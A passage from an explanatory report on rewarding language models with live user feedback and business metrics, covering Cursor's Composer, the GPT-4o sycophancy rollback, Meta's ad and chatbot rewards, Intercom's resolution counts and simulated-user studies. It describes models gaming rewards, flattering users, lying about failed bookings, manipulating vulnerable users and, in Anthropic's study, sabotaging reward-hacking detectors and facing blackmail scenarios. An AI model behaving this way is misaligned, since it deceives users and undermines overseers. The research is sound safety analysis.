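A broken call therefore avoided the penalty for failure, as "I don't know" did for OpenPipe's email agent. If, for illustration, a success scores 1, a failure −1 and a broken call 0, a broken call scores higher on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below one half.

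Training could make broken calls more common even though Cursor never rewarded them. Each time a valid attempt fails, the update makes similar attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so other responses become more likely, including broken calls. Jackson and colleagues do not describe this mechanism, but it would be enough to produce what they saw.

Cursor fixed the loophole by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt earns more on average whenever it has any chance of success. A company could create the same loophole by excluding crashed tests or unreadable files from its training data, if the model can cause those crashes or write those files.

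The second exploit was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed, because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened.

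Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. It then changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour, but Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula. One simple possibility is a small penalty for any response without an edit. With the invented rewards above and a penalty of 0.3, the model should edit when its chance of success is above 35 per cent. But a flat penalty also applies to necessary questions. A better reward for a question might depend on whether users keep the edit that eventually follows it.

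A score of zero for doing nothing suits Tab much better than Composer. Programmers don't ask for Tab's suggestions, so offering none when the model is unsure is often helpful, whereas someone who asks Composer to repair a program expects an edit.

Composer 2.5 later exploited synthetic training tasks, not live use. It recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache and decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside interface. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that monitoring agents found these exploits.

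SpaceX has since bought Cursor. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) dates the purchase to 14 August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November.

### Which faults users would catch

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any step between collecting a reaction and turning it into a reward. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with, because people trying to finish their work are "less forgiving" than a simulation, where a model that hacks its reward just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but both exploits arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

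Their examples are also weak evidence that users catch such faults. Cursor found the second exploit through its own monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how it found the first. The broken calls probably annoyed users, but that could not lower the reward while Cursor was discarding those responses.

Whether users expose a fault depends on what they can see and how soon they can see it. Nobody has measured the effects in this table, but they follow from the kinds of reaction Cursor describes.

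| Fault | What the user sees | Likely effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The program no longer runs | An error within minutes | Falls |
| The model asks a needless question | A short delay | Changes little |
| The code has a hidden security flaw | A program that works | Rises |
| The model praises a poor design | A pleasant answer | Rises |

An edit can also stay because fixing it would take more effort than leaving it. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Their feedback should then reveal more of the faults that are visible when the task ends, but not a security flaw that someone finds six months later.

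In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a response with a heart. Users did this for about 0.1 per cent of messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active the following week, though this was only a correlation.

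They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model with different reward weights on predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
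| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one exchange, the version that gave hearts the most weight said goodbye at every turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

The 28 per cent gain is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses, while 2,080 more responses per 100,000 contained "bye". In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart. If that ratio held in the live test, the extra goodbyes accounted for about two of the 28 extra hearts. Most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the most visible change.

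The version with the worst habit therefore scored highest in the live test. Han and colleagues identified the habit by reading responses, and they chose the weight of 0.1 as the better balance. They also found that their reward model poorly distinguished factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised proper refusals. They recommend using it to approve a new model only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

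Cursor's claim is more plausible for code than for conversation, because users have a reason to complain when a program fails. But neither product's reward measured whether the user needed to be asked a question. Questions became more frequent in Composer because edits could be penalised, and less frequent in Meta's model because users reacted to goodbyes with hearts.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first attributed this to too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

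The April 2025 ChatGPT update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users, like the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed memory and used fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

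An invented example shows how separate tests could miss this. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid or a flattering answer. The main reward scores the candid answer 0.2 higher, while the thumbs signal, which gets a quarter of the total weight, scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher. Another change to training halves the candid answer's lead on the main reward.

| Changes in the update | Lead of the candid answer |
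|---|---|
| Neither | 0.200 |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.050 |
| Other change only | 0.100 |
| Both | −0.025 |

The candid answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer does, so training would favour it. OpenAI did not publish its reward weights or the results of a run without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell from its accounts how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings.

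OpenAI's tests before release gave mixed results. Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

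The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings had also become part of the reward, so they were no longer an independent check. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it still wouldn't have shown whether that approval was warranted.

OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than its testers' objections and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, estimates that a review of this kind produces hundreds of signals, and acknowledges that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. A vague objection from a few experts is hard to weigh against a favourable result from many users, but a company can turn the objection into a test. If a claims specialist at the insurer thinks new letters sound too eager to please,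 the insurer can take 200 claims in which the customer misreads the contract and count how often each version agrees with the mistake.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported widespread complaints that the model supported even outright delusions, and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "we missed the mark".

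OpenAI then changed its release rules. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. In training, it said it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. That might reduce the reward for flattery, but a user who enjoys flattery can stay satisfied for a long time.

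### When only a few users reward the fault

Flattery of most users will show up in a random sample of conversations, but a fault that affects only a few users is harder to find. Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had demonstrated this danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users, whose ratings came from other language models.

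The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs ratings better than methods that need pairs of responses. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest model and trained on those with especially high or low ratings. They repeated this until the ratings levelled off. The 128,000 starting conversations covered four situations.

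In the first scenario, users who were tempted by drugs, violence or theft rewarded a therapy chatbot for encouraging them. In the second, users could not see that a booking tool had failed. In the third, they asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. The starting model behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging harmful acts, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and agreeing with extreme opinions.

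In these first runs, every user gave feedback that rewarded the fault. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users giving such feedback. Encouraging everyone would have lowered the ratings from the other 98 per cent. But the prompts described each user's character, and the model learned to encourage users described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot while giving the rest appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

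Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. After the run with 2 per cent, the model's scores were no different from the starting model's. The benchmarks contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful advice.

Two remedies also worked poorly. Mixing in safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging users from booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

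The study used no real users and set up the feedback so that harmful answers could earn high ratings. It therefore shows what training can do if some people give such feedback, but doesn't measure how many people do. Several Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed the harmful behaviour.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the four situations, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and found large differences between them. It differed from the earlier study in using GRPO, making half of the simulated users vulnerable, and measuring how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

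| Situation | Rank correlation between model size and extra harm to vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice on trying something harmful | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy task and more harmful in the other two. To find out why, the researchers gradually made the advice task more like the therapy task. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and harm. The correlations approached those of the therapy task only after the researchers also removed differences in writing style that revealed which users wanted approval. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but also to be better at picking up subtle signs of what a user wants to hear.

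Safety training provided some protection in the therapy task. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful behaviour. But a test before training would not have identified the models at risk. Three models from one family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all treated the two groups the same before training, yet the 4-billion-parameter model later became more harmful than smaller models in the family. Eshuijs and colleagues relied on simulated feedback, and their results may not extend to much larger models.

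For the insurer, an average rating could hide a similar problem. Suppose 2 per cent of customers give high ratings to any letter that hints at payment, and the model learns to recognise them from how they write. A small random sample can easily miss a rare fault, so the insurer should sample separately from groups such as customers who ask for reassurance. Specialists should judge the letters without seeing the ratings.

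### Who noticed, and how quickly

| | Cursor's Composer | OpenAI's GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measured | Edits kept, dissatisfied messages, waiting time, how often the model edited | Offline tests, thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices, patterns of use |
| What revealed the fault | A falling editing rate, for the second exploit | Testers' impressions before launch, user feedback and other monitoring afterwards |
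| Who objected | Cursor's own team | Some expert testers, then users, outside experts and former executives |
| How long it lasted | Not published | About five days, from the start of the release to the end of the rollback |

The GPT-4o case partly supports Cursor's claim about real users, because users helped to expose the fault within days. But many did so by complaining publicly, whereas the A/B results had favoured the update. Complaints help only if someone reads them and can act on them. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users could also compare its answers online, while an insurer's customers each see only their own letters.

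Cursor did not have to rely on complaints, because it was already counting how often the model did its main job. OpenAI had no similar count of how often GPT-4o agreed with users who were wrong. The insurer could track how often it gives a decision, asks for more information or promises payment in its letters, and investigate any sudden change, even if customers seem happier.

A short training cycle can also increase the harm from a missed fault. The GPT-4o update was a single version, so training did not keep reinforcing the flattery while OpenAI decided what to do. A company that retrains every five hours could complete 24 cycles in the same five days, and each cycle could make an unnoticed fault more common.

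## Clicks, sales and resolved enquiries as the reward

Most companies already count the results that earn them money, such as clicks on an advertisement, purchases, or enquiries that an automated system closes without help from staff. A company can train a model to raise one of these counts without hiring labellers. It also gets a result from every customer, whereas few users press a thumbs-up button. But customers can click, buy or stop writing for reasons the company would not want to encourage.

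### Training on past clicks

Advertisers on Facebook can use Meta's Text Generation tool, in which a language model rewrites their text in several ways and they choose which versions to run. Meta first trained the model to imitate curated examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then trained a successor, AdLlama, on the clicks that earlier advertisements had received.

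The data came from advertisers who had tried several human-written texts for one advertisement, keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. For each pair of texts, the researchers marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as preferred. They used only English texts with at least 2,000 views, which gave them about 7 million pairs. They then trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They also trained a model to predict the click-through rate itself, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

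The reward model picked the better text in only about 57 per cent of pairs unseen in training. Some of its apparent errors may be due to wrong labels. If 3 per cent of readers would click on one text and 3.15 per cent on another, and each text got 2,000 views, the better text would have the higher click-through rate only about 61 per cent of the time. The tool that collected the data also looked for the text that attracted the most clicks while the advertisement was running, so the two texts in a pair may have reached different people.

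Meta then trained a 7-billion-parameter model against this reward using PPO, with penalties for length and for drifting from the imitation model. The reward rose reliably, but after a certain number of steps the texts became irrelevant or repetitive, a case of over-optimisation. To choose which saved copy of the model to use, the researchers used a small round of human comparisons and a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data. The second model was also trained on clicks, so its training gave it no basis for penalising texts that won clicks by exaggerating.

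### The live test on Facebook

For ten weeks from 16 February 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 versions of their advertisements. The click-through rate was 6.7 per cent higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3 per cent of views compared with 3.1 per cent. The standard error was 0.03 on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 95 per cent interval for the gain of about 0.7 to 13 per cent. Without adjusting for differences between advertisers, the rates were 3.44 per cent with AdLlama and 3.04 per cent with the imitation model.

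Advertisers with AdLlama also ran more versions of each advertisement, an average total of 19.9 compared with 16.8. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But Facebook's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so having more versions works like best-of-n, and part of the gain may come from the larger choice instead of better wording. The two groups of advertisers may also have competed for the same readers. If AdLlama's texts drew clicks away from the other group, the gain would shrink once every advertiser had the model.

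The researchers describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. If 2 per cent of clicks led to a purchase, detecting a 6.7 per cent rise would take about 113,000 views per text for clicks and about 5.8 million for purchases.

| | Measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | Clicks, views, number of advertisements and versions | Purchases, refunds, profit, whether the text kept to the advertiser's instructions |
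| Readers | Whether they clicked | Whether the text was accurate, whether they regretted the click or the purchase |

Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, nevertheless call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. More clicks may well bring more sales, but a text that attracts curious people who don't want the product would also raise the click-through rate. The advertiser has to select each text before Facebook shows it, which provides one safeguard. Advertisers know their products and can reject a false claim, but they also have a reason to accept one if it might bring a sale.

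### How Intercom counts a resolution

Jiang and colleagues suggest using their method to train customer-support agents, with resolution rates as one possible reward. Intercom sells other companies a customer-support agent called Fin and charges $0.99 for each enquiry it resolves, so Intercom's income depends on what counts as a resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out the rules.

| What the customer does | Does it count as resolved? |
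|---|---|
| Replies that the answer helped | Yes, as a confirmed resolution |
| Leaves satisfied, without replying | Yes, as an assumed resolution |
| Leaves annoyed, without replying | Yes, as an assumed resolution |
| Asks for a person | Usually not |
| Returns to the same conversation for more help | No, and Intercom removes the charge |
| Leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question | No |

When Fin runs on another company's support software, Intercom assumes an enquiry is resolved if the customer has not replied within 24 hours of the last answer, according to its *Fin pricing*. The enquiry therefore counts as resolved even if the customer gives up and telephones the next day.

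Sher lists a further exception. If a customer asks for a person, Fin can be set to collect some information first, and if the customer then stops replying, Intercom still counts and charges for a resolution. A reply from the company's staff doesn't change the count unless the customer has asked for more help. Intercom once told customers that a staff reply did change the count, and corrected the statement in the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*.

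Training a model to raise this count would reward guessing. The invented figures below describe 100 customers with an ambiguous question. If the model asks a clarifying question, a quarter of them drop out, but the rest are more likely to get the right answer. Of those who get a wrong answer, 40 per cent leave without complaint.

| | Answers at once | Asks a question first |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who leave before getting an answer | 0 | 25 |
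| Right answer | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong answer, customer gives up | 20 | 6 |
| Wrong answer, customer asks for help | 30 | 9 |
| Counted as resolved | 70 | 66 |

Answering immediately solves ten fewer problems but produces four more recorded resolutions, so a reward based on resolutions favours it. Cursor's coding model had the opposite incentive, to ask questions instead of making edits, because its reward could penalise an edit but not a question.

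### Fin Apex's results

In March 2026 Intercom replaced the general-purpose model that wrote Fin's answers with its own model, Fin Apex 1.0. According to Intercom figures reported by VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1 per cent of enquiries, compared with 71.1 per cent for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Elsewhere Intercom advertises a 2.8 per cent higher resolution rate, which is the same two-point gap expressed as a percentage of the 71.1 per cent rate.

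Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) also reports that one large gaming customer's rate rose overnight from 68 to 75 per cent. That increase is not comparable with the two-point gap, because Fin had until recently been using Claude Sonnet 4.0, which is older than both models in that comparison.

Reliably detecting a two-point difference takes about 7,900 conversations per model. Fin handles more than two million a week, so Intercom could collect enough, but VentureBeat gives no sample size or margin of error. At Fin's volume, two extra points would bring in about $40,000 a week in fees.

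The larger doubt is that Intercom does not break the 73.1 per cent down into confirmed resolutions and assumed ones, where the customer left without replying. In another forum thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, one customer put its confirmed rate at close to 30 per cent. If about 40 of every 100 conversations end in an assumed resolution, an extra 5 per cent of those customers leaving with their problem unsolved would be enough to erase Apex's lead. Intercom's claim that Apex made up 65 per cent fewer facts than Claude Sonnet 4.6 is evidence against this explanation of the lead, but nobody has published a check of the assumed resolutions.

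*Fin's CX Model Suite*, from Intercom, claims that the next version, Apex 2.0, achieves 8.6 per cent more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and 16.5 per cent fewer hallucinations (invented statements). It gives no new overall rate to compare with 73.1 per cent. Confirmed resolutions are a better measure because they leave out customers who give up. But a model could also raise their number by asking more often whether its answer had helped.

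Intercom's *Resolution Rate* puts Fin's average across all customers at 76 per cent, up from the 67 per cent that VentureBeat reported in March. This average also rises when companies improve their help articles or send Fin easier questions. Intercom acknowledges in *The next leap forward for Fin* that "not all resolutions are equal", but a quick question and a long dispute count the same in the rate.

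### Whether resolutions were part of the reward

Intercom's accounts do not make clear whether it trained Apex on the resolution count or only used the count to test the model. VentureBeat reports that the company built reinforcement-learning systems "grounded in real resolution outcomes", which suggests that resolutions affected the reward. Intercom credits its own evaluations and billions of data points from service conversations, and confirms that it trained Apex on data from Fin's live use. None of these accounts gives a formula for the reward or explains how the reward treated a customer who left without replying.

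If resolutions were part of the reward, the 73.1 per cent figure is also weaker evidence, because the company would have trained Apex to raise that figure and then used it to compare Apex with models that had no such training.

Intercom describes several checks that would limit the damage. A small model classifies customers' replies as positive, negative or neither. Another decides when to hand a conversation to a person, and Intercom does not charge if Fin detects frustration and hands the conversation over. Intercom says Fin also checks each answer for accuracy and safety before sending it.

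Intercom's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* warns that a vendor has a conflict of interest when its own AI decides whether its agent resolved an enquiry, especially if it charges per resolution. It proposes a quality score for every conversation, but Intercom's own AI produces that score too. A company that buys Fin, Intercom's agent, can get a more independent check by having its own staff read a sample of assumed resolutions.

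### Competing for simulated customers, voters and readers

Meta and Intercom published no measure of whether their models misled people more after training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, made this the main question of an experiment in three simulated markets. Models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles.

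For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one. The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the version that the majority chose, along with the reasoning it had written before that version. The other method, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 items in each setting and tested them on 1,024 others. The prompts told the models to stay truthful.

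GPT-4o compared each test message with its source and flagged misleading content. The table shows the results of training with text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models' messages equally.

| Setting | Model | Win rate of trained model | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
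| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80, although the article reported at least 78. Training also raised the share of campaign statements flagged as populist from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly more common for both models.

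The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from the Llama model trained by the simpler method and the second from the one trained with text feedback. The "sales" are also wins in a comparison between two pitches, not actual purchases.

The evidence is strongest for Qwen's social-media posts. GPT-4o checked all the messages three times, and the number of posts it flagged as misleading rose from 16–18 out of 1,024 before training to 48–50 after. The evidence is much weaker for Llama's sales pitches. The three checks flagged 18, 26 and 26 pitches before training and 28, 26 and 26 after, so the whole increase comes from one check. People who labelled 100 of the messages agreed with GPT-4o on 88, which is reasonable but not enough to establish a change of a few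 messages in a thousand.

### What a simulated audience can't show

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of by biographies. The models' win rates rose again, but the harms were less consistent. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misleading sales pitches increased by 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. Election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6 per cent. How much a model learns to mislead therefore depends partly on the audience it is trained to persuade.

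The researchers also tested the sales result on people. Participants saw pairs of pitches, one from the original Llama model and one from the model trained with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. This supports using the simulation to predict which sales pitch people prefer at first sight. El and Zou did not run the same test for elections or social media.

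The participants did not face the consequences of a purchase, though. Real buyers can return the watch case if it turns out not to be silicone and warn others in a review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise false claims, which could reduce the problem. They also suggest that a simulated audience may favour messages written in its own style.

The results also allow a rough estimate of how much the misleading messages helped. GPT-4o flagged 2.6 per cent of the trained Llama model's sales pitches. Even if all of these had won, and honest replacements would have won half the time, replacing them would lower the win rate by only 1.3 points, out of a gain of 5.9. The same calculation gives at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points for Qwen's posts, and 3.2 of the 4.9 points for Llama's campaign statements. A seller could therefore replace the flagged pitches with honest ones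 and keep most of the gain in sales.

A seller would also gain less from this training if its rivals did the same. Two equally trained models would each win about half the comparisons, as before, but customers would read more misleading pitches. El and Zou call this a race to the bottom.

### Arguments for and against business results

Jiang and colleagues argue that clicks have an advantage over labels because thousands of people in effect rate each text, while a labelled comparison usually reflects the view of one person or a few. Clicks also show what people do when nobody has asked for their opinion. To get a click, a policy has to persuade a person, so it can't succeed by writing text that a grader misreads, as the rubric-trained policies did.

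That protection applies only to real clicks. During training, a model that predicted clicks scored AdLlama's output, and AdLlama learned to exploit that model's errors. The live test used real clicks, which AdLlama could not fake by repeating itself. A business result is more reliable as a test than as the basis for a reward model, provided the company also checks what the result doesn't measure.

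Clicks, sales and resolved enquiries don't measure harm to other people. A reader who clicks on a misleading advertisement loses time or money, but the click still counts in the advertiser's favour. El and Zou point out that a company which spreads false claims rarely pays for the damage unless a court finds it liable. These rewards also miss harm that is discovered later. A customer may discover that Fin gave a wrong answer weeks after the conversation has closed, and an insurer may learn only from a regulator that its letters misstated customers' rights.

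Collecting more data doesn't help with either problem. Seven million pairs can show precisely which texts people click on, but not which ones are true.

### Adding an accuracy check

A company can pay out the business reward only when a response passes an accuracy check. Suppose an honest text gets a click with probability $b_h$ and a misleading one with probability $b_m$, and the check catches a share $d$ of misleading texts. Misleading readers then earns more reward on average only if

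$$(1-d)\,b_m > b_h$$

If 3 per cent of readers click on the honest text and 3.6 per cent on the misleading one, a check that catches just over one misleading text in six removes the advantage. But a check does not miss at random. It can reject "silicone" every time by comparing it with the product description, yet always accept a vague phrase such as "high-quality materials", which appeared in another pitch from El and Zou's trained models. Training would then favour the vague phrase.

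The evidence for such checks is mixed. Telling a model to be truthful did not prevent the increases in El and Zou's experiment. A judge that penalised unsupported claims worked for OpenPipe's headline writer. Williams and colleagues used a filter that stopped their booking assistant from lying, but it led the assistant to discourage bookings instead. Intercom's lower hallucination figures are encouraging, but they come from comparing whole models, so they don't isolate the effect of any check.

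El and Zou propose running their tests for misleading content during training and using the results to suppress it, though they warn that no set of tests will cover every fault. Suppliers can also block some uses, as OpenAI's service did when it rejected their attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election material, but they found no comparable restriction on sales pitches or social-media posts.

### Waiting for later outcomes

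A company can also delay the reward until it knows more. Intercom does this in its billing by removing the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a stricter rule for chat, which counts a resolution only after 72 hours without activity and only if an AI check finds the answer relevant.

Neither rule would necessarily catch a customer who comes back by email or telephone. evidueMaker (2026) asked how often this happens in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a thread on Intercom's user forum. One user, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had done a few audits and typically found only a handful of conversations that counted as resolved although the customer was still struggling. The user mostly blamed customers for not following Fin's advice. This is one company's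 informal count, and several people in the thread, including evidueMaker, were developing or selling tools for such audits.

Another user explained that a company can measure it by matching resolved conversations with later contacts from the same customer through any channel, first within 72 hours and then within seven days, and reading a sample to see whether the problem was the same. If the agent can issue refunds, the company should also check that the money was paid, since a customer may leave happy with a promised refund that the system never issued.

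Waiting for later results makes training slower, and those results are often too rare to compare two individual texts, as with purchases on Facebook. A company can still train on the early result and use the later one to decide whether to keep the new model. Meta could have compared purchases and refunds across all the advertisers in its test, where the totals are much larger.

The insurer has the same problem if it rewards its model for each claim that closes without further contact. Waiting for the appeal period to end would still miss customers who believe a wrong refusal, so specialists need to read a random sample of unchallenged refusals. If 20 out of 200 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 6 and 14 per cent. The insurer can compare the error rates of the old and new models before it relies on the number of closed claims.

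## Whether exploiting one reward changes a model's behaviour elsewhere

The exploits described so far, such as the broken tool calls of Cursor's coding model, spoiled the work that the reward was meant to improve. A company can look for that damage because it knows which task it trained the model on. If the same training also changed the model's behaviour on other tasks, such as searching files or answering a medical question, the change would be harder to notice.

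Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. Nature Asia describes a study in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, using 6,000 examples. The model then behaved in concerning ways on subjects unrelated to coding. Researchers call this spread from one kind of bad behaviour to other, untrained kinds "emergent misalignment". The finding may not apply to exploiting a reward, because insecure code is harmful in itself, while passing a test by a trick may hurt nobody.

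### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether such tricks have the same effect, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). They took a language model that had only learned to predict text and showed it ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem. They trained some versions on synthetic documents about these exploits, which are artificial articles written to look like ordinary training text, and described the exploits to other versions in the prompt. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks whose tests they knew could be exploited.

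The model learned to exploit the tests, and its behaviour worsened in situations the training had not covered. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for the study itself, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model anyone can download. They used 103 programming problems and changed the tests to treat wrong answers as correct. The prompt hinted at ways around the tests. Training took one pass through the problems, with only 24 updates. By the end, the models that had learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt.

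Two of the tests for misalignment place the model in a fictional office. In one, the model learns that a new system will soon detect any misaligned reasoning, and it has information it could use as blackmail to stop the system. In the other, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate the evidence. Jose and Stastny combined these results with eight ratings from simulated conversations into one score.

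The score rose when the models began to hack. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. It also did not rise in a control that used the same problems with the weaknesses repaired, so 24 updates of reinforcement learning on code did not cause the change by themselves.

### Why cheating might spread

The proposed explanation is that, in the text from which the model first learned language, people who cheat on tests often also lie, hide the evidence and resent supervision. If the model represents these traits together, a training update that makes cheating more likely can make the others more likely too, even if the reward never scores lying or sabotage.

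An experiment by Jose and Stastny supports this account. They trained a model on about 19,000 synthetic documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, then trained it to hack coding tests. Afterwards, the model gave many more answers based on consequences to unrelated ethical questions. Neither the documents alone nor the hacking alone had this effect. How learning to hack changed the model's other behaviour therefore depended on what the model already associated with hacking.

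Wang and colleagues propose a different explanation in their survey of reward hacking. A policy may learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and then look for ways to satisfy any evaluator it meets. This would explain why cheating on one task leads to cheating on another, but not why a model resorts to blackmail in a test that offers no reward. Both accounts could be true of the same model in one training run.

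### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Anthropic's researchers found three remedies that worked, including preventing the hacking and adding more varied safety training. Safety training that used only ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved when using tools.

The last remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to state in the training prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable. This one-line change reduced misalignment at the end of training by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still exploited the tests in more than 99 per cent of attempts. According to Jose and Stastny, it was the most reliable of the remedies Anthropic tested.

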